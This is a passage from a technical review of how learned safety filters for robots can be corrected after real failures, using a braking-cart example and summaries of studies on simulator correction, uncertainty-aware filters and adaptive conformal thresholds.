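Moving a filter's threshold changes how many actions it refuses but does not make its scores more accurate. To improve the scores, a developer has to retrain the safety function, and a real failure can guide that retraining by showing where the simulator was wrong. In a direct update, the developer adds the failure to the safety function's training data. In a simulator correction, the developer adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the failure, simulates many variants, and retrains the safety function on them.

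The cart brakes at 5 m/s² in simulation but only 4 m/s² in reality. It is 0.65 m from the wall and rolling toward it at 2 m/s. The filter allows coasting because this brings the cart to 0.45 m, where the simulated value is still +0.05. At the next check, the filter blocks further coasting and the backup policy brakes fully, but the cart hits the wall at 0.63 m/s.

### Labelling the crash

A direct update starts by labelling the run backward from the crash. At 0.63 m/s, the cart needed another 5 cm to stop, so the lowest margin is −0.05 m. The minimum backup assigns this value to every braking step.

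| Time since braking began | Distance | Speed | Old value | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.45 m | 2.0 m/s | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 s | 0.27 m | 1.6 m/s | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 s | 0.13 m | 1.2 m/s | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 s | 0.03 m | 0.8 m/s | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The steps before the braking are harder to label, because the run doesn't show which action caused the crash. Coasting at 0.65 m was the mistake, since braking there would have stopped the cart 0.15 m short of the wall. Coasting one step earlier, at 0.85 m, was harmless. If the developer labels each step with the lowest margin in the rest of the run, as Ahmed and Begum do in their main recipe, both actions get −0.05 and the filter learns to raise a false alarm at 0.85 m. The minimum backup avoids this by labeling coasting at 0.85 m with the value of the best action at 0.65 m. That action is braking, and its value is positive.

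But the minimum backup can also leave the real mistake uncorrected. Suppose the update lowers the value of full braking at 0.45 m to −0.05 but leaves the old estimate for braking at 90% of full force at +0.03, when its true value is about −0.07. The best action at 0.45 m still appears safe, so coasting at 0.65 m does too. A network would probably lower both values together because the two actions are so similar, but a robot arm has many very different actions that the failed run never tried, and their values may stay too high.

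The developer can avoid both problems by training the value under the fixed backup policy. The value at 0.45 m then depends only on full braking, so coasting at 0.65 m gets a value of −0.05, while coasting at 0.85 m keeps its positive value.

### How much weight should the failures get?

The new labels contradict the simulated data. Suppose the training set has a million simulated steps, 100 of them close to 0.45 m and 2 m/s and labeled +0.05. Five real crashes add 25 steps, one of them near the same state and labeled −0.05. If every step counts equally, the crash only lowers the average label there from +0.05 to +0.049.

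The usual remedy is to give the real steps a fixed share, ρ, of the training:

loss = (1 − ρ) × average error on simulated steps + ρ × average error on real steps

With ρ at 1.5%, the weighted average of the labels near the crash falls to −0.036, so the state is classified as unsafe. But with ρ at 10%, a training batch of 256 steps contains each of the 25 real steps about once, and after 10,000 batches the network may have memorised those steps without learning anything about the brakes.

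Removing the simulated data would end the contradiction, but it would leave the network with almost nothing to learn from except crashes. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix of safe and unsafe runs in a simulated navigation task. With only safe runs, the world model learned to predict that nothing would go wrong, and the resulting policy often violated the constraints. With only unsafe runs, the policy became too cautious to complete the task.

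Training the wrong network on failures can also do harm. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, recorded 200,000 steps of a simulated wheeled robot driving through one cluttered room. A tenth of the steps came from runs that ended in a collision. Since no run lasted more than 200 steps, the data contain at least 100 crashes. The researchers trained navigation policies in four ways and tested them in the same room and two other simulated rooms.

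| Training method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful runs | 13.1% | 82.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on successful runs | 12.3% | 83.3% |
| The same, with collisions mixed in | 14.8% | 80.8% |
| The same, with collisions used only for the value estimates | 10.9% | 85.3% |

Mixing the collisions into the training data gave the worst result. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the policy imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than average. With this study's settings, an action one point below average still counts 37% as much as an average one, so the policy partly learns to repeat the moves that led to crashes. The best method used the collisions to lower the value estimates but had the policy imitate only successful runs.

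The differences are small compared with the variation between trials, which was 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points for each method. The best method also reduced the collisions' share of value training from 10% to 1.5% to keep the robot from becoming too cautious. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two changes helped. The method's networks drive the robot rather than filter another controller's actions. For a filter, the same reasoning suggests using failures to train the safety Q-function but not to train any backup policy that learns by imitation.

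After the update, the developer still has to recalibrate the threshold on failures not used in training. If only ten real failures exist and five are used for training, recalibrating on the other five can't guarantee a miss rate below 17%.

### Correcting the simulator

The crash also sets an upper limit on the cart's real deceleration. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres, and 0.45 m wasn't enough from 2 m/s, so

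a < 2² / (2 × 0.45) = 4.44 m/s²

If the developer sets the simulated braking deceleration to 4.44 m/s² and retrains, the edge of the unsafe set moves at every speed. Updating the safety function directly changes only the values near the crash, unless the network generalises.

| Speed | Original boundary | Direct update | Simulator correction | True boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.11 m | 0.13 m |
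| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m | 0.50 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.90 m | 0.90 m | 1.01 m | 1.13 m |
| 4 m/s | 1.60 m | 1.60 m | 1.80 m | 2.00 m |

The simulator correction removes half the error at every speed, because a single equation links all the speeds. With direct updates, the simulated data that the developer kept in the training set keep the values at other speeds from changing. If each crash corrects values within 0.5 m/s of the crash speed, covering speeds from 0 to 4 m/s takes at least four crashes. If the boundary also depends on the cart's load and the slope of the floor, with four ranges for each, covering every combination takes at least 64 crashes.

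A detailed record makes the crash more useful. If the developer knows only that the cart crashed, the deceleration could be anything below 4.44 m/s². If the cart also recorded its impact speed of 0.63 m/s, the developer can calculate the deceleration directly:

a = (2² − 0.63²) / (2 × 0.45) = 4.0 m/s²

This is the true value, so one well-recorded crash corrects the boundary completely.

Developers who vary the simulator's physics from run to run can narrow the range instead of choosing one number. If the simulated braking deceleration varied between 4 and 6 m/s², the crash rules out everything above 4.44 m/s². *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes an established version of this method that uses real runs to shift the range of simulated conditions toward those of the real robot. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo write in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy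 Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) that developers often need several rounds of refining the policy or adapting the simulator with real data.

### Simulating the cases near the boundary

Once the simulator reproduces the crash, the developer can vary the speed, distance and load to create thousands of simulated crashes from one real crash. The most useful variants lie near the edge of the unsafe set, where a small error changes the filter's decision.

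Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Nudge*, present a way to find these cases. Their simulated robot arm moves between standing bottles and may push them, but no bottle may tilt by more than 15°. The safety function scores each bottle separately, and the lowest score decides whether an action is safe. It first learned from 1,200 runs with four bottles. The researchers then refined it in 47 rounds:

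1. Choose states whose score is close to zero.
2. Recreate the whole scene in the simulator.
3. Take up to four actions, each time the one that the function rates safest.
4. Label the states by what happened to the bottles.
5. Retrain the function with the new labels.

The main purpose was to reduce false alarms, because the first version often made the arm freeze among many bottles. The same procedure can find misses if the developer re-simulates states that the function scores as just barely safe. (Jin and colleagues state the opposite, that re-simulating states with negative scores makes the filter more cautious, but this looks like a slip, since those states can only turn out to be false alarms.)

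With the stricter of two settings, the refined filter kept every bottle within 15° in tests with 4 and 10 bottles. With 20 and 40 bottles it sometimes failed, but the largest tilt in the failed runs averaged only 18° and 19°, compared with 68° and 46° when the arm moved without a filter. The labels cover only the next four steps, so a state that leads a bottle to start falling on the fifth step could be wrongly labeled safe. All training and testing took place in simulation, without any real failures. If the simulated friction is wrong, re-simulating the boundary makes it more exact for the simulated bottles, but doesn't correct for how real bottles behave differently.

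A world model can also generate variants of a failure. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a world model called Prophet that produced realistic-looking failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target, even after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. A small amount of data was enough to adapt it to the team's own robot. But a generated failure can look realistic and still happen under the wrong conditions. A video of a cart hitting a wall looks convincing whether the model puts the point of no return at 0.40 m or 0.50 m, and only real measurements can show which is right.

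A simulator cannot reproduce some failures because it lacks the physics that caused them. TAIL-Safe's digital twin, for example, has no friction setting that would make an object slip. The developer must either add friction to the simulator or update the safety function directly with the real slips.

### Several explanations for one crash

A simulator correction depends on the developer explaining the failure correctly. Weak brakes could explain why the cart crashed from 0.45 m, but so could brakes that work as simulated and start at least 0.025 seconds late, during which the cart travels at least 5 cm. The distance sensor could also read at least 5 cm too high. Each explanation implies a different boundary at other speeds.

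| Speed | Brakes at 4.44 m/s² | Brakes 0.025 s late | Sensor 5 cm too high | True boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.11 m | 0.13 m | 0.15 m | 0.13 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m | 0.50 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.01 m | 0.98 m | 0.95 m | 1.13 m |
| 4 m/s | 1.80 m | 1.70 m | 1.65 m | 2.00 m |

Attributing the crash to the sensor corrects only 5 cm of a 40 cm error at 4 m/s. A record of the cart's speed during the crash would show whether the brakes were weak or late, because weak brakes slow the cart gradually from the start, while late brakes do nothing at first and then slow it at the simulated rate.

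The failure may also have a local cause, such as a wet floor in one place. Weakening the simulated brakes everywhere would then make the filter refuse safe actions on dry floors. The developer can instead simulate both wet and dry floors, but this helps only if the filter receives some information about which kind the cart is on.

A direct update doesn't require an explanation of the failure, so it can't apply a mistaken one at other speeds. It may therefore suit a failure nobody understands, such as a cup slipping out of an apparently good grip. The correction would then cover similar cups and grips, but perhaps nothing else.

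### Forgetting a corrected mistake

Once a corrected filter brakes in time, the cart stops crashing, so new training data contain only safe runs. Many systems train on a buffer that keeps the most recent steps and deletes the oldest. If the buffer holds a million steps and the cart records ten a second, the buffer deletes the crash data after about 28 hours of operation. Further training can then push the safety function's values near the wall back up until the cart crashes again.

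In their 2016 work on "intrinsic fear", Lipton and colleagues described this cycle, in which learning agents can forget catastrophes they no longer encounter and then repeat them. To prevent this, they trained a second network to recognise states close to a catastrophe and used it to lower the value of entering those states.

A simpler precaution is to keep every real failure in a separate buffer and include some in every training batch. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) supports keeping older data more generally. It reports more than 100 training runs that fine-tuned simulation-trained policies on a robot arm, a quadruped and a race car, and found that keeping earlier experience stabilized the training of the value estimates. Those estimates predicted task rewards, so the result may not carry over to a safety function, where the important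 examples are much rarer.

Developers can also limit how much an update changes a network. *SLowRL* (2026) adapts a quadruped's walking policy to the real robot by training only a small correction to the network, while a separate safety filter protects the robot. Adaptation was 46.5% faster on average than with standard training. A similar limit might keep training on a few crashes from disrupting the rest of a safety function, but this experiment updated the walking policy and its task-value estimates, not the filter.

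### Failures that the filter selects

Failures from a filtered robot are a biased sample because the filter has already prevented most of the ones it can detect. Suppose a robot encounters 100 unsafe cases, and its filter catches 90 and misses 10. If every catch prevents a failure, the log contains 10 failures, all from cases the filter missed. The 90 correct refusals look the same in the log as false alarms.

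Each failure is therefore valuable for training, since it corrects an actual error. But a developer who trains mainly on these 10 cases may weaken the filter on the other 90 without noticing, because the log has no labelled examples of them. Simulated failures can preserve the filter's performance on those 90, as long as the simulator reproduces them accurately.

Calibrating on the same kind of failures, those the old filter missed, tends to make the new filter stricter than necessary. A threshold that catches 90% of them will probably catch an even higher share of the failures the old filter already caught, provided the update hasn't made the filter worse at detecting those. The overall miss rate may then be about 1% when the developer asked for 10%, with extra false alarms as a result.

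Some of the failures may come from a poor backup policy rather than from a violation the filter missed. If the filter predicts the best possible outcome, lowering its values for those failures would only make it stricter, so the developer should improve the backup policy instead.

### What happened on real robots

Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an early model for filters that learn from failures. Its safety function estimates the risk of a future violation, so here a high score means danger:

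Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′, a′)

The signal c is 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.95, an action certain to cause a violation ten steps later scores 0.60. The function first learns from recorded violations. When a proposed action's score exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over from the task policy.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, built on this idea with FARL, a system that uses a world model to predict the next few steps and add up the risk of a violation in them. Before the robot starts to practise, operators record successful runs, recoveries from near-failures, and failures they cause on purpose by steering the arm. For the real Franka arm, each kind took 10 to 20 minutes per task to record. The researchers report 40 to 80 trajectories but don't make clear whether this is the number for each kind or for all three.

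The arm then practised three tasks for 50 episodes each: pushing an object without hitting a wall, pushing an object around a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball that had to stay within bounds. FARL reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with practice without a filter. The comparison counts failing steps, so one long collision can count several times. Li and colleagues give the number of failing steps for each task only in a chart.

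During practice, FARL updated only the task policy. It kept the world model that predicts failures fixed, and it also kept the recovery policy fixed because there was too little failure data to train that policy further. The 73.1% therefore measures what a filter achieves after learning from deliberate failures, but does not show whether the failures that still happened could have improved it.

In simulation, FARL still had about 950 failed episodes in a million steps of a pushing task, 880 in a ball task, 3,400 in pushing around a wall and 1,900 in pushing past a vase. In each, either the filter missed a violation or the recovery failed, and FARL used none of these failures to correct the filter. When the researchers replaced the world model with a safety function like Recovery RL's, failures rose by 92% in the ball task and by 14 to 32% in the others. The type of safety function matters,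 but the functions in this comparison also stayed fixed during practice.

Cao and colleagues updated the safety estimates on a real robot. Their system, FOSP, controlled a Franka arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. It used no simulator for this task. It was initially trained on 200 real runs steered by people, including 50 in which the arm hit an obstacle. The arm then faced three new tasks that changed the obstacles' shape, the target's shape or the number of obstacles.

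After every practice run, FOSP added the run to its data and updated the world model, the estimates of future cost and a function u(s) that estimates the chance of a violation:

u(s) = max{ violation now, γ × u(s′) }

This is a yes-or-no version of the minimum backup, with the sign reversed so that a high value means danger. FOSP also trained a new policy while keeping the original one unchanged. The robot chose between the two policies, favouring actions with a high expected reward and a low expected cost.

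| New task | Tests with a collision before practice | During practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 2 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| 3 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Across the three tasks, collisions fell from 32 to 14 in 60 tests, which is too large a drop to be chance. Cao and colleagues don't say how many collisions the robot learned from. They describe the practice as 40 gradient steps in one place and 40 trials in another. If it was 40 trials at the collision rates in the middle column, the arm would have hit an obstacle about 16 to 18 times per task.

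FOSP comes closest to showing that a small amount of real experience can make a robot safer by updating its safety estimates. However, the policy changed at the same time, so the arm may have collided less because it learned better routes, not because its safety estimates became more accurate. The practice data also included successful runs, and no comparison isolates the effect of the collisions.

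### Can a guarantee survive the update?

Each correction produces a new system that might be worse than the old one. If each correction has an independent 1% chance of letting an unsafe system through, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 corrections will do so.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, address this problem with a test called Dejavu. It certifies a new policy before the robot uses it, using only real runs of an older policy known to be safe. Here "safe" means that the expected total cost of violations stays below a limit. The test estimates the new policy's cost by reweighting each recorded step:

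weight = product of (new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of the action) over all steps so far

Suppose the old policy brakes 20% of the time in some state and the new one brakes 60% of the time. A recorded braking step then counts three times as much, and a recorded coasting step half as much. The test computes an upper confidence limit on the new policy's average cost and approves the policy only if this limit is low enough. A poor simulator can increase the amount of real data needed, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

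The test covers an unlimited number of updates by dividing a fixed error budget among them. In the simplest version, the first test gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. With a budget of 5%, those three tests can have at most a 2.5%, 0.8% and 0.4% chance of approving an unsafe policy. The full method needs less data because it reuses recorded runs after a rejection and passes on the error budget after an approval.

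A developer could treat a nominal policy and its corrected filter as one new policy and test the combination, but two of the method's requirements make this difficult. The new policy must not have learned from the old policy's real data, so the developer would have to keep the failures used for the correction separate from the runs used for the test. The old policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new one is likely to take. If the old filter always let the cart coast at 0.55 m and the new one always brakes there, the recorded runs contain no braking at that distance to reweight. Even small differences between the policies compound because the weights multiply, so ten braking steps in a row with a weight of 3 each have a combined weight of 59,049.

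Approval would also not show that the filter's miss rate is low. A nominal policy that rarely proposes unsafe actions can keep the expected cost below the limit even if the filter misses most of them.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) instead uses a policy that estimates the conditions around it and adjusts its risk tolerance while it runs. The paper claims a theoretical safety assurance despite the sim-to-real gap, but this assurance too applies to a policy, not to the errors of a separate filter.

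### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have taken a safety Q-function trained in simulation, measured its miss rate on a real robot, added a few real failures and measured the miss rate again. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports a related result for its failure detector, which is designed for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A version trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs had an F1 score of 0.523 on a real robot, compared with 0.478 for one trained and calibrated only on real data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, so it doesn't give the miss rate. The comparison also leaves out the simulation-trained detector before calibration, so it doesn't show how much the real data improved it.

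A direct test would need real cases with known outcomes. For the cart, the researchers could start it at various speeds and distances from a foam wall, brake fully, and record whether it stops before the wall. This would correctly label each start as safe or unsafe under the actual backup policy, and the researchers could test every version of the filter on the same recorded starts without further crashes. The false alarm rate is the share of safe starts that the filter marks as unsafe.

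The researchers would set aside these test cases and use other failures for the correction, perhaps 1, 3, 10 and 30. They would repeat each correction with different failures, since one crash may be much more informative than another. The comparison should include the original filter, the same filter with a new threshold, a direct update and a simulator correction. It should also include a version trained on an equal number of real successes, because any real data might improve the filter.

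All versions have to be compared at the same false alarm rate, because otherwise an update that lowers every score would look like an improvement. Some test cases should differ from the failures used in training, for example in speed, to show whether the correction generalises. Others should be cases that the original filter caught, to show whether the updated filter still catches them.

Testing the correction would take far more failures than making it. Suppose the original filter misses 20% of unsafe cases and the corrected one misses 10%, because it catches 12% of unsafe cases that the original missed and misses 2% that the original caught. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 110 real unsafe cases, even if three crashes had been enough to correct the filter.

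## Can a filter adapt without waiting for failures?

A robot that rarely fails produces little data for correcting its filter, but it collects other evidence at every control step. It can measure how uncertain its world model is about an action and how far a prediction was from the next observation, and it can check whether the safety value was lower than expected. Its sensors may also detect changes around it, such as a new obstacle. Four methods use these signals to make a filter more cautious before the robot fails.

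### Counting uncertainty as failure

A world model can make a dangerous action look harmless if its training data never covered the danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose world model had no data from inside one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the prediction showed the car jumping to a safe position elsewhere. A safety function trained on such predictions learns to rate the area as safe.

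Their filter, UNISafe, treats an action as a failure if the world model can't predict its outcome reliably. To measure this, five to ten small networks each predict the next latent as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. They train on the same data but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. The uncertainty score is

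u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks predict, such as a block wobbling when the arm touches it. Suppose two networks predict the cart's position, each with a spread of 1 cm. With the version of entropy that Seo and colleagues use, u is 0 if the two means are equal, 0.38 if they are 2 cm apart, and close to 0.69 if they are far apart. The score u measures disagreement, not error, so it is also 0 if both networks predict the same wrong position.

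UNISafe adds u to the latent z to form an augmented state, with a new margin function:

ℓ(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if u exceeds ε. The minimum backup passes this negative margin to earlier states, so the filter also blocks actions that would later force the robot into unfamiliar states. The backup policy learns from the same margin and steers the robot toward familiar states. If u exceeds ε even for the backup action, the robot stops and waits for a person.

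Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε using familiar runs they had kept out of training. For a real robot arm playing Jenga, they used 30 such runs. For each run, they found the uncertainty level that 90% of its steps stayed below, then set ε to the 28th-smallest of these 30 levels. This gives at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of the steps in a new run of the same kind will exceed ε. Because this conformal calibration uses familiar runs instead of failures, it limits false alarms but provides no guarantee about misses.

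The threshold matters a great deal. In one test, a simulated car had to stay out of a region that never appeared in its training data:

| Uncertainty threshold | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| Calibrated value | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 56.1% | 1.3% |

(Seo and colleagues count "safe" as the positive class, so their false-positive rate is the miss rate.)

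### How many failures can uncertainty replace?

A second test with the car varied how much the filter could learn from failures. The car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert runs that never entered the unsafe set, plus up to 1,000 random runs, some of which entered it. The table compares UNISafe with LatentSafe, the filter without an uncertainty score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states accepted and the share of unsafe states refused, so random guessing gives 50%.

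| Random runs added | Unsafe share of the data | Accuracy of the failure classifier | LatentSafe, balanced accuracy | UNISafe, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 90% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 91% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 89% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 8.9% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

With no failures in its data, LatentSafe did no better than guessing. Its classifier was 82% accurate, but the obstacle covers about a fifth of the area, so labeling every state safe would score about 80%. UNISafe reached 84% with the same data and 93% with ten random runs. With 500 random runs, the uncertainty score made no difference. In the 50-run version, UNISafe cut the miss rate from 30% to 5% but raised the false alarm rate from about 2% to 7%.

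This test suits UNISafe unusually well. The expert runs used the true safety value to turn back at the edge of the unsafe set, so the boundary of the familiar data matched the boundary of safety. The exception was outside the car's arena, where states were unfamiliar but safe, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with LatentSafe and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for LatentSafe. When the nominal policy was trained by imitation, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

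The researchers replayed 50 recorded runs that had made a real Jenga tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter threshold. With 4 collapses in 50, the true rate for UNISafe could be from about 2% to 19%. The test can't measure false alarm rates because all 50 recordings ended in failure. UNISafe had also already learned from failures, since its training data included 90 failed runs.

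### Moving the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal filtering, or ACoFi, leaves the safety function unchanged and adjusts how strict the filter is while the robot works. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the Q-value of each action with the value that the next observation supports:

R = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) }

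error score = max{ Q(s, a) − R, 0 }

R is the target from the discounted safety equation, calculated with the state the robot actually reached. The score is positive only when the situation turned out worse than Q predicted.

Suppose the cart is 0.85 m from the wall and coasting toward it at 2 m/s. The filter predicts that it will reach 0.65 m at the same speed, so Q is +0.25, ignoring discounting. But the floor slopes toward the wall, and the cart reaches 0.64 m at 2.2 m/s. It now needs 0.48 m to stop, so the value is about +0.16 and the error score is 0.09.

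ACoFi keeps a list of these scores and takes a high quantile of them, q. It accepts the next nominal action only if

Q(s, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) ℓ(s)

where ε is a small fixed safety margin. With γ near 1, the threshold is roughly q + ε, so errors of 9 cm make the filter intervene about 9 cm earlier.

The quantile itself also adapts. The filter keeps a running error allowance αₜ, and q is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the scores. After each step,

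αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

The target α is the share of errors the developer accepts, and errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With α at 20% and λ at 0.05, an error lowers the allowance by 4 percentage points and every other step raises it by 1 point. The allowance therefore levels off only when about one step in five is an error. After a long series of errors, q becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over, regardless of what the nominal policy proposes.

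### What the long-run guarantee covers

This update rule keeps the share of errors close to the target without any assumption about how the surroundings change. After T steps,

| share of errors − α | ≤ ( max{α, 1 − α} + λ ) / (Tλ)

With the settings above, the right-hand side is 17/T. After 1,000 steps, the share of errors is between 18.3% and 21.7%. After 100 steps, it could be anywhere from 3% to 37%, and after 15 steps the formula guarantees nothing.

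An error here means that the learned value fell below the limit the filter predicted, so in the long run the nominal policy's actions bring the learned value below ε in at most 20% of all steps. This limits the share of such steps but not the chance of each failure. If a robot checks its actions ten times a second, a 20% limit allows 120 bad steps a minute, and a few of them may be enough to cause a crash. The guarantee also applies to the learned value, which can stay positive while the real robot is about to fail.

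Huriot and colleagues also state the limit as a share of the steps that the nominal policy controls, but their proof doesn't support this stronger claim. In one of their tests, the backup policy controlled about 424 of every 1,000 steps. If all 200 errors permitted per 1,000 steps fell in the other 576, about 35% of the nominal policy's steps would be errors.

Both experiments took place in simulation. A car drove toward a goal past two obstacles while random disturbances changed its speed, its steering or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

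| Disturbance | Bad steps, fixed threshold | Bad steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

A step counted as "bad" if the learned value was below the safety margin, whether or not the car hit something. The guarantee would have allowed about 120 bad steps per run, so the guarantee explains little of the good result.

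In the second experiment, a car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, a fixed threshold averaged 140 bad steps per run. ACoFi averaged 54 with a target of 50% and 20 with a target of 10%. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi. Most of the lost progress therefore came from using a filter, not from adapting it.

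### Searching for the worst nearby state

ACoFi's error score compares the safety function with itself, and both numbers in that comparison may come from the same faulty world model. A more direct check is to compare the world model's prediction with what the robot observes next. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the distance between the latent that the model predicted and the latent inferred from the new observation:

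eₜ = ‖ zₜ − ẑₜ ‖

A quantile of recent errors, chosen by the same adaptive rule as in ACoFi, becomes a search radius q. The filter then looks for the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted next state:

V̄ = min V(z), over all z with ‖ z − ẑₜ₊₁ ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

Suppose the model predicts that the cart will be 0.45 m from the wall at 2 m/s, a state with value +0.05. If recent predictions of the distance were off by 2 cm, the worst nearby value is +0.03 and the filter accepts the action. If they were off by 10 cm, the worst nearby value is −0.05 and the filter refuses it. The search radius is capped at q_max, which comes from earlier runs, to keep the search away from latents that correspond to no real scene. The filter starts each deployment with the radius at this cap and narrows it if the predictions prove accurate, whereas ACoFi starts with no allowance for error.

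The approach guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius stays below a limit. For Cao and Bansal's real robot, the probability is 75% and the limit is 45% plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps in the run. A ten-second run at 15 steps a second has 150 steps, so the limit is 56%. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ.

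Even a state inside the radius can have the wrong value, because the safety function learned its values from the faulty model. If the cart's real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, those values are based on too short a stopping distance, even when the cart's position is known exactly.

Cao and Bansal first compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi in two simulations. In one, a car entered a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. In the example run, their filter steered the car away from an obstacle, while the other three let it collide. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, but UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed, because its networks all made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because, according to the learned value, the car was becoming safer.

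In the second simulation, a Franka arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal tested it with the world model's ordinary errors, and then with larger errors they created by changing the model's time step or delaying its camera images.

| Outcome | Ordinary errors | Added errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Cao and Bansal's filter did about as well as the others | Cao and Bansal's filter had the most |
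| Failure | Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest | UNISafe had the fewest, and Cao and Bansal's filter had far fewer than LatentSafe and ACoFi |
| Incompletion | No filter's rate is stated in the text | UNISafe often stalled, and incompletions also rose with Cao and Bansal's filter |

The counts for this test appear only in charts. UNISafe stalled because the arm's movements varied enough that UNISafe's networks often disagreed, and it treats every disagreement as a failure. Cao and Bansal's filter can let the arm pass through unfamiliar states if the predictions there prove accurate. Some of its runs were incomplete because the nominal policy had never learned to resume a task after an intervention.

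In the hardware test that followed, a Franka arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the camera images were ten steps old, a delay of about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter's search took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters, but fit within the 67 milliseconds available.

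### Recomputing the value after a visible change

A larger search radius makes the filter more cautious but doesn't correct the safety function. If the robot can sense what has changed, it can recompute the function instead. RefineCBF and HJ-Patch, two related methods from Tonkens and colleagues, do this. Both store the value function, h, on a grid of states and start from the existing version (a "warm start"), which saves time when most of it is still correct.

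RefineCBF updates every grid cell repeatedly:

h ← min{ ℓ, h + Δ × r }

Here r is the rate at which h changes if the robot takes its best action against the worst disturbance, and Δ is a short time step. Taking the minimum with ℓ immediately lowers the value of every state that touches a new obstacle. Further updates lower the values of the states that lead to those states.

HJ-Patch uses h + Δ × min{0, r}, so values can only fall, and it updates only the cells that may need correcting:

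1. Select the cells where h is close to zero, which lie along the edge of the unsafe set.
2. Update those cells.
3. Keep the cells whose values fell and add their neighbours, but only those still near the edge.
4. Repeat until no cells remain.

When a new obstacle appears, HJ-Patch adds the affected cells to the list. If the motors weaken or the disturbance grows, it puts the whole edge back on the list, because the change could affect any part of it. HJ-Patch is fast when the error is local, but unlike RefineCBF, it can't reopen an area after an obstacle has gone.

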